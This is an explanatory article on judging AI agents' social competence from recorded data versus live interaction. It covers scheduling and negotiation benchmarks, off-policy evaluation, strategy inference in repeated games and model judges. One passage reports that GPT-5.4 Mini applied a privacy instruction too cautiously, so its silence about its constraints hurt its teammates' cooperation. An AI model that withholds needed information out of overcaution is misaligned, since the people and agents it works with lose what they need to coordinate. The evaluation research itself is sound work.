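# Judging the Social Competence of AI Agents from Recorded Data and from Live Interaction

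## What counts as social competence, and what separates a record from a live test?

Social competence is the ability to reach good outcomes with other people or agents by acceptable means. Psychologists mostly use the term for children, but it also applies to AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps, usually using a large language model. AI agents now arrange meetings, negotiate prices and divide up programming work, and how well they do these tasks depends partly on what other people or agents do.

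Evaluators judge an agent's social competence offline or through live interaction. Offline assessment uses existing material, such as written test questions, transcripts or recorded games, and nobody responds to the agent during the test. In live interaction, the agent's actions affect what it encounters next.

### Cooperation, negotiation and norm-following

*The building blocks of social competence* (Junge, Valkenburg and colleagues, 2020) adopts the psychologist Linda Rose-Krasnor's definition of social competence as effectiveness in interaction. Her model separates this effectiveness from the measures researchers use for it, such as questionnaires filled in by parents or teachers, and from the underlying skills, such as controlling one's emotions. Researchers disagree about which skills to include. Some treat taking another person's perspective as a skill that produces competence, while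 others treat it as a sign of competence itself. A machine's test score should likewise be kept separate from the competence it is meant to measure. The score's validity is the degree to which it supports the claim someone bases on it.

*Behavioral observation of prosocial behavior and social initiative*, a study of preschoolers, uses a definition of social competence as the ability to balance one's own needs appropriately with those of others. This excludes a successful bully, who would count as competent if effectiveness were the only criterion. It also excludes a pushover, because the balance requires a child to voice needs and set limits as well as to help and share.

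Three parts of social competence matter most for AI agents. Cooperation means acting with others toward a result that benefits everyone involved, as when two flatmates carry a sofa downstairs and each watches for when the other needs to stop. Negotiation means reaching an agreement between parties who want different things, as when the buyer and seller of a used bicycle settle on a price. Norm-following means keeping to a group's shared expectations, written or unwritten. For example, a dinner guest may see a row of shoes by the door and take off her own without being told.

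The parts of social competence overlap. *CooperBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that write software together, treats cooperation as depending on negotiating compatible solutions, communicating intentions, and understanding others' goals. Agents working together did much worse than a single agent given the same total workload, so an agent that is good at a task is not necessarily good at working with a partner.

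### Agent, policy, partner, record and score

Suppose Ines needs an hour-long meeting with two colleagues, Jonas and Ruth, and asks her AI assistant to schedule it. The assistant can see her calendar but not theirs. An evaluator judging this assistant calls it the focal agent. Jonas and Ruth, or the assistants acting for them, are its partners. The term "partners" includes rivals and bystanders as well as allies.

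The assistant's policy is the rule by which it chooses its next action from what it has seen so far. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) defines it formally for a contest in which language-model agents met unfamiliar partners. Given any history of observations and actions, the policy assigns a probability to each action the agent could take next. A policy therefore includes how the agent would reply to messages that nobody has sent it yet. It belongs to the whole agent, not just the language model inside it. Entrants to the contest submitted only the code around the model, which handled things like memory and calculation, and this code was enough to make their agents differ.

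The record, or log, of a finished interaction consists of its observations, messages, actions and outcomes. The transcript is the part that contains the messages. A score is the number or verdict an evaluator derives from the evidence. Smith and colleagues write it as s(G, π), where π is the focal agent's policy and G is the scenario, which includes both the rules of the situation and the partners' policy. The same assistant might score well with obliging partners and badly with stubborn ones, so a single score describes how the agent performs with particular partners.

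### Outcome and process

A booked meeting is an outcome, but it may be a poor one. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, an assistant fields a meeting request from another agent, and the outcome score runs from 0 for the mutually free slot that is worst for the user to 1 for the one that is best. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trains small language models on the same kind of measure and gives the formula:

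score = (v(chosen slot) − v_min) / (v_max − v_min)

Here v is the value the user places on a slot. If Ines values the three possible slots at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, any of them would complete the task, but booking the one she values at 0.5 gives a score of 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43.

This formula counts only the user's interests. Microsoft gave the requesting agent the reverse of the user's preferences, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead gave five assistants with private calendars a shared scheduling problem and measured how much they disrupted existing appointments beyond the minimum that a solver with full information could find. In games where some appointments were more disruptive to move than others, GPT-5.4 Mini and Llama 4 Maverick each booked about 77 percent of their meetings. Their avoidable disruption averaged 1.49 and 0.24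 points per game, respectively, where moving one errand counted as 1 to 3 points.

To explain a gap like that, an evaluator has to look at how the agent went about the task. Zou and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 Mini mentioned its own costs or constraints far less often than the other models did (6.3 against 29.2 percent), which left its teammates with little information for deciding who should move what. The instructions required every agent to keep its exact costs private and to describe difficulty only in general terms. Some of the silence may therefore have come from following this rule too cautiously, and it hurt cooperation.

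Microsoft measures process by comparing each of the agent's decisions with what a fixed "reasonable agent" procedure would have done in the same state. That procedure gathers the relevant facts before acting, opens with a position that favours the user, and concedes only when better options have run out. An agent that accepts the first offer can still get a good slot, and Microsoft labels that case "lucky". In a second task, bargaining over a product, all four models ended with prices that gave away nearly everything. GPT-4.1 neither gathered information nor pushed back in 95 percent of cases, while the other three mostly bargained diligently, a difference that measuring outcomes alone would have missed. The procedure still reflects the designers' own idea of a good advocate, and Microsoft acknowledges that pushing too hard for a slot with a senior executive could damage a relationship the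 user cares about.

### When an evaluation is interactive

A long conversation does not necessarily count as live interaction. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes any evaluation as a way of turning the evidence an evaluator accepts into a judgment. For an evaluation to be interactive, the system must operate in a loop with something outside itself, such as tools, users or other agents. What the system encounters next must depend at least partly on what it did earlier, and that dependence must matter to the judgment.

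A scripted dialogue fails this test however many turns it has. If an evaluator writes twenty messages from Ruth in advance and sends them one by one, her next message will be the same whether the assistant offers her Tuesday, insults her or leaks Ines's medical appointments. An agent's private reasoning does not qualify either, since nothing outside the agent takes part in it. A brief exchange can qualify if the reply changes what the agent then has to deal with. The last condition also rules out some tests with responsive partners. If the evaluator scores only the politeness of the assistant's opening message, for example, Ruth's reaction does not affect the result.

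Xuan and colleagues offer this definition as a position, and no experiment could prove it right. For social competence, it needs narrowing. An assistant that edits a calendar changes what it will later see there, which makes the task interactive in their sense even if no other party is involved. A live social test differs from a record in that another party could respond to the agent being judged.

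### From written items to live people

The kinds of evidence can be ordered by how freely a partner can respond, and the meeting between Ines, Jonas and Ruth can illustrate the full range. This order is not a ranking of quality, because a carelessly built simulation can be more misleading than a good log.

In a written test item, the evaluator describes the three colleagues in a paragraph and asks which slot the assistant should propose, or how Ruth probably felt when Jonas moved the meeting for the second time. Xu, Qin and colleagues (2026) object in *From Vision to Interaction* that such tests treat the agent as an observer of social life, when its job is to take part. Putting all three calendars in the question also removes some of the difficulty. As Zou and colleagues point out, a single agent that has all the information can often solve such a problem without having to learn anything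 from others.

The next kind of record shows other people or agents interacting without the focal agent. A log of how the office's human secretaries arranged meetings, for example, contains the local customs, and an evaluator can check whether the assistant would have made the same proposals. Such logs can also be used for training. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (2025) considers an agent that learns to cooperate with a population by first observing its members interact.

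An AI agent's own logs record interactions in which it took part. When the assistant arranged last month's meetings, Ruth replied to it, but only to the messages it sent. We can't determine from the log how she would have responded to a different proposal. If the developer has updated the assistant since then, the log shows how an older version behaved.

Replay tries to get around this by running the current assistant through last month's conversation while the partners repeat their recorded behaviour, whatever the assistant does. The exchange makes sense as long as the assistant behaves much as the old version did. But if it suggests Wednesday where the old version suggested Tuesday, the recorded Ruth still agrees to Tuesday, and from then on the recorded replies don't respond to what the assistant says.

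An evaluator can train a model on Jonas's old messages, or on those of many people like him, and use it in his place. Unlike the records themselves, this model, called a human proxy, can respond to the assistant. If the assistant suggests Wednesday, the proxy replies to that suggestion. It is uncertain how closely the reply resembles what Jonas would have written, especially in situations the records don't cover.

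An evaluator without suitable records can create a simulated conversation partner instead. A simulated user is a language model instructed to play a person, such as Ruth, who dislikes early mornings and wants to know why Ines is always busy on Thursdays. A simple script can also work if its replies depend on what the assistant says, for example by refusing any morning slot and asking for an afternoon one. Microsoft used the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, as the other party in every test, so that differences in score would reflect the assistant being tested. However, an assistant may do well under this setup because it suits that particular counterpart. Xuan and colleagues recommend checking whether the conclusions hold when the counterpart changes.

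Independently built AI partners supply some of that variety. Jonas and Ruth now have assistants from other developers, and the three must agree on a slot. This arrangement is called cross-play. In self-play, an agent meets only copies of itself, which may understand one another through habits that no outsider shares. CalBench mixes assistants based on different models in the same game. *MASBench* (2026) sets a similar task, in which each agent sees only its own busy times and speaks in turn in a conversation open to all. A neutral agent checks after each round whether they have agreed. Smith and colleagues vary an agent's partners in another way. In their "visitor" scenarios, a focal agent joins a majority with a different policy. When that majority is cooperative, the test is whether the focal agent can work out the group's conventions and adapt. In "resident" scenarios, the majority shares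 the focal agent's policy, which has to hold up against a minority that behaves differently.

The real people, Jonas and Ruth, are at the far end. They can lose patience, remember last week's mix-up, or give up on the assistant and call Ines.

Every live test also leaves a record of the agent's past behavior, which can be analyzed like any other. Zou and colleagues computed costs and fairness from the stored traces of their games, and a model judge, which is a language model that scores transcripts against written criteria, can assess a live test's transcript as easily as an old office log. A live test differs from existing records because the partners can react to the agent under evaluation, and the evaluator can run the same meeting again with other partners to see what changes.

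### Why evaluators want offline methods, and why they doubt them

Cost is the clearest reason to evaluate agents offline. Xuan and colleagues note that a live evaluation can require long runs, many repetitions, human or simulated counterparts, and judgment of the whole course of events, while a written test only requires checking an answer. Smaller research groups may not be able to afford a live evaluation. Xuan and colleagues accept that fixed questions are often the better design, and would use live interaction only for claims that need it as evidence.

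Tests on records are also easier to repeat. Every agent can face the same written items, whereas a small change to a live test, such as an extra retry, can change an agent's opportunities and make two results hard to compare. Testing on records also keeps an agent's mistakes from affecting other people. The invented calendars in CalBench include an intake appointment at an eating-disorder clinic. No assistant in the main tests revealed that kind of detail, but with real calendars, a single leak would have harmed someone before anyone could score it.

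In *Human-on-the-Bridge*, Bousetouane (2026) grants that logs let developers find recurring failures and compare versions of an agent, but argues that they underrepresent rare, serious risks and cannot test cases that have yet to occur. He works for ProofAgent.ai, whose software runs adversarial tests on agents, so he has an interest in that conclusion, though the point about missing cases does not depend on his product. Statisticians can use methods known as off-policy evaluation to estimate how one policy would perform from records that another produced. These methods depend on coverage, the extent to which the records contain the situations and actions that the new policy would bring about. For example, if Jonas accepted the first slot offered in every recorded meeting, the log doesn't show how Ines's assistant would handle a refusal.

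## What can a record reveal about how an agent would treat other partners?

An agent's policy also determines how it would act in situations that never came up, so two agents can leave identical records and still treat new partners very differently. Statistical methods can get more information from old records than a first reading does, but they can't remove this limit.

### Identical records from different agents

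Economists often study cooperation with a game called the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 points and the other earns nothing.

Suppose one agent always cooperates and another plays tit for tat, which means it cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. With a partner who always cooperates, both agents cooperate every time and earn 3 points a round. Their records are identical, so an evaluator could not tell the agents apart by any analysis of those records. Over ten rounds with a partner who always defects, the agent that always cooperates earns 0 points, while tit for tat defects after the first round and earns 9 points, 1 in each of the remaining nine rounds.

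Even a partner who always defects doesn't reveal every difference between agents. A "grim" agent cooperates until its partner defects once, then defects for the rest of the game, so against a constant defector it makes the same moves as tit for tat. To distinguish the two, an evaluator needs a partner who defects and then resumes cooperating. The table gives the points each agent earns in ten rounds.

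| Agent | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects | Partner defects only in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 27 |
| Tit for tat | 30 | 9 | 29 |
| Grim | 30 | 9 | 41 |

The grim agent gets its 41 points by exploiting a partner that follows a fixed script and keeps cooperating for seven more rounds. A person would probably have stopped cooperating, so the score is weak evidence of how the grim agent would do with people.

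Punishment is often missing from records because the threat of it works. If Ruth's assistant knows that Ines's assistant abandons a meeting after one broken promise, it has a reason to keep its promises, and the log then contains no abandoned meetings. Similarly, a record can show forgiveness only if a partner has done something wrong. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had several models play repeated games with one another and with simple human-like strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced, always defected after the other player had defected just once. A log of its games with steady cooperators would have made it look reliably cooperative.

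### Inferring a strategy from recorded choices

Experimental economists have the same problem with people. They see a participant's choices and want to know the strategy behind them. In 2011, Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette introduced the strategy frequency estimation method, which has since become a common tool. The researcher lists candidate strategies and assumes that each player follows one of them but occasionally makes mistakes. The method then estimates the share of players using each strategy.

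Let β be the probability that a player makes the move their strategy prescribes, and let φ_k be the share of players who use strategy k. If player i's choices match strategy k in m_ik of T rounds, the method looks for the shares and the value of β that maximise

log L = Σ_i log( Σ_k φ_k · β^(m_ik) · (1 − β)^(T − m_ik) )

Suppose β = 0.95 and a player cooperates for ten rounds with a partner who does the same. Always cooperate, tit for tat and grim all match ten choices out of ten, so every way of dividing the shares among them gives the same value of L. The method therefore cannot distinguish a population that always cooperates from one that plays grim. Now suppose the partner defects once, in round 3, and the player keeps cooperating. Always cooperate still matches all ten choices, but tit for tat misses round 4, which divides its likelihood by 19 (0.95 / 0.05). Grim misses seven rounds,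 which divides its likelihood by almost 900 million. An evaluator can therefore learn more from a single defection by the partner than from hundreds of rounds of mutual cooperation.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested whether the method recovers real strategies by having participants reveal the strategies they were using. They compared these with the strategies that statistical methods inferred from round-by-round choices, and the methods did fairly well. It helped that always defect, tit for tat and grim made up the majority of the strategies participants chose, so a short list of candidates captures most of what people do in this game. The same list may not capture what AI agents do.

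Short games make the inference harder. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) applies the method to people who played the prisoner's dilemma against an AI. It includes only the most common strategies because, with short histories, a longer list might fit noise or leave several answers equally good. The estimated share of grim players was 55.6 percent with communication before play and 43.2 percentage points lower with repeated communication. The share playing always cooperate rose to 40.1 percent. These two strategies prescribe the same moves until somebody defects, so the estimated shift depends on the rounds after a defection, no matter how many rounds of mutual cooperation the data contain.

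*Nicer Than Humans* (2024) uses the method to profile language models. Each model's game history gets a score between 0 and 1 for how closely it resembles each classic strategy. The scores need not add up to 1, so a history can score high for several strategies at once.

People who read records by eye also have to choose between explanations that fit equally well. In the experiments reported in *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, participants looked at prisoner's dilemma histories and built models of the strategies that might have produced them. They were good at identifying punishment strategies and unconditional ones, but when the data fitted several strategies equally, they tended to infer punishment. An evaluator who reads a friendly transcript may likewise assume that the agent would punish defection, even though the transcript gives no evidence that it would.

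### Estimating a new agent's score from an old agent's records

Strategy estimation describes the agent that produced the records. Developers often want to know how a different agent, such as the next version, would do with the same partners. Off-policy evaluation estimates this. Its basic tool is importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded episodes that the new agent would produce more often than the old one did.

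Suppose Ines's old assistant opened with a morning slot in 80 percent of its requests to Ruth and an afternoon slot in 20 percent. The resulting meetings scored 0.4 on average after a morning opening and 0.7 after an afternoon opening, for an overall average of 0.46. The new assistant reverses the proportions, so each recorded morning episode gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and each afternoon episode gets 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 4 × 0.7 = 0.64. This is the new assistant's expected score with Ruth, even though the two have never exchanged a message.

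With longer conversations, the weight has to account for every step. Let h_t be everything both sides have said and done before step t, a_t the focal agent's action, and b_t the partner's reply. Write μ for the old (logging) policy, π for the new (candidate) policy, and q for the partner's policy. The two agents would produce the same episode with these probabilities:

P_old = Π_t μ(a_t | h_t) · q(b_t | h_t, a_t)

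P_new = Π_t π(a_t | h_t) · q(b_t | h_t, a_t)

Dividing the second by the first gives the weight. The partner's probabilities appear in both products and cancel, which leaves

w = Π_t π(a_t | h_t) / μ(a_t | h_t)

If R_i is the score of episode i and w_i its weight, the estimate from n episodes is (1/n) Σ_i w_i R_i. It is correct on average because each episode appears in the log with probability P_old, and multiplying by the weight, P_new / P_old, gives the probability it would have with the new agent.

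The evaluator doesn't need to know how Ruth makes decisions. If she turns curt after two rejected proposals, the recorded episodes with two rejections already include her curtness. If a new assistant rejects more proposals, the evaluator gives those episodes more weight, so the estimate, unlike replay, takes her reaction into account.

The formula fails when μ is zero for something the new agent would do. If the old assistant never proposed an evening, no recorded episode shows how Ruth responds to one, and reweighting the episodes can't change that. Extra assumptions sometimes narrow the possibilities. For example, a seller who accepted 80 euros would presumably also have accepted 90. Many deployed agents make the problem worse because they always choose the same action in a given situation, so even a very long log contains no alternatives to reweight.

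Combining logs from several agents can help. *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies* (Kallus, Saito and Uehara, 2020) studies cases with a single decision and shows that the pooled logs need to cover the new policy, but no individual log has to. If one secretary always offered mornings and another always offered afternoons, their combined records can be used to evaluate an assistant that offers both. In that setting, knowing which policy produced which record does not make the best estimator more precise. With social partners, this is true only if Ruth answers both secretaries in the same way. If she is friendlier to one of them, an evaluator who pools the records will mistake her affection for a preference about time slots.

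### Partners who treat the new agent differently

Ruth's probabilities cancel only if she responds to the same history in the same way, whichever assistant she is dealing with. She may not. She might have heard that the new assistant gives in easily, or she might stop trusting any assistant after a colleague's bad experience. Her policy is then different in the two products, and the correct weight has an extra factor at each step:

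w = Π_t [π(a_t | h_t) · q_new(b_t | h_t, a_t)] / [μ(a_t | h_t) · q_old(b_t | h_t, a_t)]

Abe and Kaneko (2021) use weights of this kind in *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, with both players' probabilities in the ratio. They can do so because they specify both policies in each pair they evaluate. A developer may have these probabilities for another AI agent, but nobody has them for Ruth's attitude toward an assistant she hasn't met.

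A partner's memory causes a subtler problem. Ruth's reply on Thursday may depend on what the old assistant did on Monday, but if each meeting counts as a separate episode, Thursday's history doesn't include Monday. The new assistant would have acted differently on Monday, so Ruth would have remembered something different. An evaluator can include Monday by treating the whole month as one episode, but this turns a log of a hundred short episodes into a single long one. If a reputation spreads among many partners, the episode would have to be even larger.

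### Why long interactions defeat the estimate

An episode's weight is the product of the ratios at each step, so it can become very large. Suppose that at each of ten steps the old agent concedes with probability 0.9 and stands firm with probability 0.1, while the new agent does the reverse. An episode in which the agent stands firm throughout has a ratio of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 at every step and a weight of 9^10, or about 3.5 billion. The new agent would produce such an episode about 35 percent of the time, while the old agent would produce it once in ten billion episodes on average.

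A log of a thousand episodes, then, almost certainly lacks the most important kind of episode. The most common kind, with ten concessions, has a weight of less than one billionth, so the estimate will usually be close to zero. If one firm episode did appear, its score would enter the average multiplied by 3.5 million. The formula is correct on average, but only across an impractically large number of logs. In this example, the weight has a mean of 1 and a variance of about 1.2 billion.

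Abe and Kaneko note that the variance of importance sampling generally grows exponentially with the number of steps. Language makes this worse because a new agent hardly ever writes the same sentence as an old one. An evaluator can group messages into types, such as "proposes a morning" or "refuses", and compare how often each agent uses each type. This keeps the ratios manageable, but it assumes that Ruth reacts the same way to rude and polite refusals.

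Statisticians have several ways to reduce the variance. The direct method trains a model to predict the score from the situation and the actions, then uses its predictions without any weights, so the model's errors carry over into the estimate. Marginalised importance sampling replaces the probability of the whole path with the probability of reaching the current situation. This works well in a board game, where many paths lead to the same position. It does not reduce the variance in a conversation if the current situation includes everything said so far, because only one path leads there.

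Doubly robust estimation starts from a model's prediction and uses weighted records only to correct the model's errors. When the model is good, the errors are small, so large weights distort the estimate less. But if nobody ever proposed an evening slot, the records contain no error to correct for that slot, and the estimate is just the model's prediction.

### Cui and Du on coverage

Estimating how one known agent would do with one known partner requires records of what that pair would do. Finding a strategy that holds up against any partner requires more than that. In *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, Cui and Du (2022) worked out how much more is needed for two-player zero-sum Markov games. In these games, the players move through a series of situations, their joint actions determine the payoff and the next situation, and one player's gain is the other's loss.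 The goal is to find a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone.

For a single agent in a passive environment, records that cover the best policy are enough to learn a good one. Cui and Du use two small examples to prove that records covering the equilibrium are not enough in a game. In each example, the first player chooses a1 or a2 and the second player chooses b1 or b2. Their choices determine a number, which the first player wants to be high and the second wants to be low.

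| | Game 1: b1 | Game 1: b2 | Game 2: b1 | Game 2: b2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a2 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |

In Game 1, the equilibrium is (a1, b1), because the first player would drop from 0.25 to 0 by switching to a2, and the second would concede 0.5 instead of 0.25 by switching to b2. In Game 2, the equilibrium is (a2, b2), because the first player would drop from 0.75 to 0.5 by switching, and the second would concede 1 instead of 0.75.

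Suppose the log contains every combination except (a2, b1). It then includes the equilibrium of whichever game is being played. But the games differ only in the missing cell, so the log looks the same for both, however many entries it has. An analyst who recommends (a1, b1) will be right in Game 1, but in Game 2 the first player could gain 0.75 by switching to a2. Mixing the actions evenly is the best anyone can do, but in at least one of the two games, the players' possible gains from switching will still add up to 0.25 or more.

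The condition that does suffice is called unilateral concentration. The records must cover each player's equilibrium strategy paired with everything the other player might do. If each player has ten actions and the equilibrium consists of a single action for each, the records need to cover 19 combinations: the equilibrium itself and nine departures by each side. That is far fewer than all 100. Cui and Du prove that no weaker coverage condition will do. They also give an algorithm that works under this one, by assuming the worst for each player about combinations with few records. Its remaining error, measured as the players' combined gain from switching, is at most of the order of

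√(C* · S · A · B · H³ / n)

apart from logarithmic factors and given enough data to start with. Here S is the number of situations, A and B are the numbers of actions available to the players, H is the number of steps, and n is the number of recorded episodes. C* measures how thinly the log covers the departures that matter, and it becomes infinite if one of them is missing. Halving the error takes four times as many episodes.

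Colleagues arranging a meeting share some interests, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. But the difficulty remains, because checking whether an arrangement is stable requires knowing what each party would get by breaking it. If two tit-for-tat players have cooperated for a year, the log covers their equilibrium path thoroughly but contains no departures from it. Logs of well-behaved agents are therefore the hardest to use for judging how well those agents would cope with bad behaviour.

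### Estimating how badly a partner could exploit the agent

An agent's average score with last year's partners may be of little use if next year's partners are unknown. Abe and Kaneko propose estimating exploitability instead, which measures how vulnerable a pair of strategies is to the worst possible opponents. For strategies π1 and π2 in a zero-sum game, it is

exploitability = max over π1′ of v1(π1′, π2) + max over π2′ of v2(π1, π2′)

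where v1 and v2 are the players' expected payoffs. Each term asks what the best possible opponent could win against one of the strategies. At a Nash equilibrium, the sum is zero.

For example, suppose two players play rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. One always plays rock, and the other picks each move at random with equal probability. Every opponent breaks even on average against the random player, but an opponent who always plays paper wins 1 point per game against the rock player. The exploitability is therefore 1, even though a record of the two players' games might suggest that they are equally good, since they break even on average against each other.

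To estimate this from records, Abe and Kaneko use doubly robust methods to estimate how well each of a set of candidate opponents would do, then take the highest value. They prove that this estimate approaches the true value as the log grows. In their experiments, doubly robust methods generally did better than importance sampling or a predictive model alone. The guarantee assumes that the probability ratios have an upper limit, so the logging policies must sometimes take the actions that a dangerous opponent would take. It also covers only opponents in the chosen set. If the set contains only opponents who play rock or scissors, the player who always plays rock appears impossible to exploit. A low estimate is therefore reassuring only if the set includes the opponents who could best exploit the agent and the records contain their moves.

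### Working with incomplete records

Two studies from 2026 address what an analyst can do when coverage is partial. *Rank Without an Oracle* (Wang, Cao and Tang, 2026) starts from the common practice of choosing a model by how well it predicts records held out from training. In a game, the model predicts the agents' payoffs from their joint actions. Suppose two agents each raise an objection 10 percent of the time, independently, and an otherwise accurate model misses an effect of 0.4 points that arises only when both object. Both object in just 1 percent of the logged cases, so the model's average squared error on the log is a negligible 0.0016. If one agent starts objecting every time, both object in 10 percent of cases and the error rises tenfold, to 0.016.

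Wang and colleagues therefore test each candidate model on the behaviour that its own and its rivals' recommendations would produce, including what happens when any agent deviates. They do this by reweighting the log, and they put error bars on the results. Their method selects the simplest model whose worst error is close to the lowest available. It selects no model if a relevant deviation is missing from the log or the error bars are too wide.

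On simulated three-player games, the method declined to answer in all 61,440 configurations where the log left out an action, and answered in about 92 percent of the others. The improvement over the usual practice was modest. In the hardest simulations, where the noise varied and no candidate model had the right form, the method reduced the average loss from choosing the wrong model by 0.014 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1, with the ordinary choice used whenever it declined. It did better in 49 percent of the games, did worse in 26 percent, and tied in the rest. Simpler versions without error bars improved the average more, but gave no guarantee about any particular answer. The method's guarantees were also loose, and it never certified that players could gain less than 0.05 by deviating. It requires the exact probabilities with which the logging agents acted, and it applies only to games with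 a fixed menu of actions, so it can't yet be used on a log of free conversation.

Nguyen and Wellman (2026), in *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, use a game that looks more like everyday negotiation. Two players divide a pool of items, each knowing only their own values for the items. They take turns proposing a division, and both get nothing if they haven't agreed after ten turns. The researchers gave their program 500, 1,000 or 2,000 recorded games. In some logs the players moved at random, and in others they used a mix of five strong strategies from earlier equilibrium calculations.

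The program trains several neural networks on the log to predict how the game works and what each player earns. Their predictions tend to differ more where the log has less data. The program then looks for good strategies inside this learned game, but subtracts a penalty wherever the predictions differ. It also favours strategies for which the log shows what would happen if the other player tried something else, a practical substitute for the coverage that Cui and Du require.

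Nguyen and Wellman measured the results by regret, the amount a player could gain by switching to the best possible reply, so lower is better. They compared their cautious search with an earlier method that treats the learned game as accurate, and with a variant of that method that also imitates the recorded players. They picked the final strategy the same way in each case, and the figures below are averages over ten runs.

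| Recorded games | Cautious search | No caution | Part imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500, strong players | 1.96 | 2.11 | 2.65 |
| 1,000, strong players | 1.22 | 1.01 | 1.98 |
| 2,000, strong players | 0.64 | 0.96 | 1.82 |
| 500, random players | 3.98 | 4.88 | 3.79 |
| 1,000, random players | 2.12 | 3.68 | 2.92 |
| 2,000, random players | 1.40 | 2.79 | 2.65 |

Caution helped in most cases, and more data helped nearly everywhere. Surprisingly, the last column shows that imitating strong players gave the worst results of the three methods at every log size. Each of the five strong strategies works when both players use it, but a mixture of them may not be stable, just as people collide on a pavement when half keep left and half keep right. Imitation did slightly better than the other methods only with 500 games between random players, when the log held too little information for the program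 to be usefully cautious.

With 1,000 random games, too much caution also increased regret, from 2.12 at a moderate penalty to 3.75 at one 50% larger. The program's predictions about the strategies it considered became more accurate, but it no longer considered the best ones. Nguyen and Wellman found a penalty that worked across their six logs but don't know whether it would suit other games.

They could calculate regret only because they had access to the real game. After the program had chosen a strategy from the log, they trained new opponents against it through live play and measured how much those opponents could gain. They write that, with the log alone, it is generally infeasible even to verify that a proposed solution is an equilibrium.

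## What can be learned by reading an agent's past interactions?

Most evaluators who work with transcripts grade what happened, without trying to estimate how a different agent would have done. The grade depends partly on who reads the transcript.

### How evaluators score a transcript

An evaluator begins with written criteria. "Was the assistant considerate?" is too vague for two readers to apply in the same way. A better criterion for Ines's assistant might be whether it offered an alternative after Ruth turned down a slot. This criterion also needs a rule for transcripts in which Ruth accepts everything, because a reader who can only answer yes or no will have to guess. Many evaluators therefore allow a third answer, "insufficient evidence".

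Several people then read and score each transcript, because they will disagree about things like tact. The evaluator usually averages their scores and reports how much the readers agreed beyond chance. Low agreement suggests that the criterion is unclear or the behaviour was ambiguous.

Human readers are slow and expensive, so evaluators often use a model judge instead. In the simplest setup, the judge receives the whole record in one prompt and returns a score with a short justification. For long records, the judge can be an agent that uses search tools to look up keywords, reread earlier events, and check whether an assistant that promised on Monday to send an agenda had sent it by Thursday.

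### SOTOPIA and its model judge

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) set a pattern that researchers still follow. Language models play characters with private goals. In one scenario, two friends are camping on a cold night with a single blanket, which one wants to keep and the other wants to share. The characters alternate for up to 20 turns, and on each turn they can speak, gesture, act or leave. The conversation is live, but it is scored afterwards from the transcript.

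To test whether GPT-4 could do the scoring, Zhou and colleagues had several online workers rate each character in 200 conversations on seven dimensions. The workers' agreement was moderate, at 0.503 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4 received the same instructions. The last two columns of the table give the correlation between GPT-4's scores and the workers' average, first for characters played by models and then for characters played by people.

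| Dimension | What the judge assesses | Range | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Did the character achieve its private goal? | 0 to 10 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Finances | Did it gain or lose materially? | −5 to 5 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | Did the relationship improve or suffer? | −5 to 5 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | Did it act naturally and in character? | 0 to 10 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
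| Social rules | Did it break norms or laws? | −10 to 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Knowledge | Did it learn something new and important? | 0 to 10 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Secrets | Did it reveal what it wanted to hide? | −10 to 0 | 0.22 | – |

GPT-4's scores correlated fairly well with human scores on whether a character got what it wanted, but much less well on whether it behaved acceptably. GPT-4 also tended to give higher scores than people did on social rules and secrets, so an agent that revealed a secret could receive only a mild penalty. The weak correlation may be partly due to how seldom GPT-4 recorded a violation. The four models it scored averaged between −0.07 and −0.11 on social rules, on a scale that goes down to −10, which suggests there was too little variation for a strong correlation with human scores.

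A judge's scores can correlate highly with human scores and still be too high or too low. If a judge added two points to every human score, the correlation would be perfect and the ranking of agents would be correct, but the scores would mislead anyone deciding whether an agent was good enough to release.

A transcript can show why a score was low. In one conversation, GPT-4 and Llama 2 had to find out whether they had a friend in common. Llama 2 kept failing to answer, GPT-4 pointed this out, and neither reached the goal. The two goal scores alone wouldn't show which model caused the trouble.

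### What later work found about judges

*SOTOPIA-Ω* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents could repeat themselves or wander off the subject without losing points for their goals. Some received perfect goal scores in conversations that had drifted after two rounds. The judge may have been right, since an agent that wants a friend to share a blanket has met its goal once the friend agrees, even if the rest of the conversation drifts. But a person would find such a partner tiresome, so the paper adds separate measures of how repetitive an agent's turns are and how relevant they are to its goal.

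A single score for a whole text also makes the judge's mistakes hard to find. *EVALET* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had a model judge mark the fragments that mattered for a criterion, label what each one did, and rate it as good or bad. In a small study, ten practitioners found 48 percent more cases where the judge was inconsistent or disagreed with them when they used this system than when they used overall scores and justifications. However, the system's overall score is the share of fragments rated good, so an assistant that wrote nineteen considerate sentences to Jonas and one that revealed Ines's diagnosis would score 95 percent.

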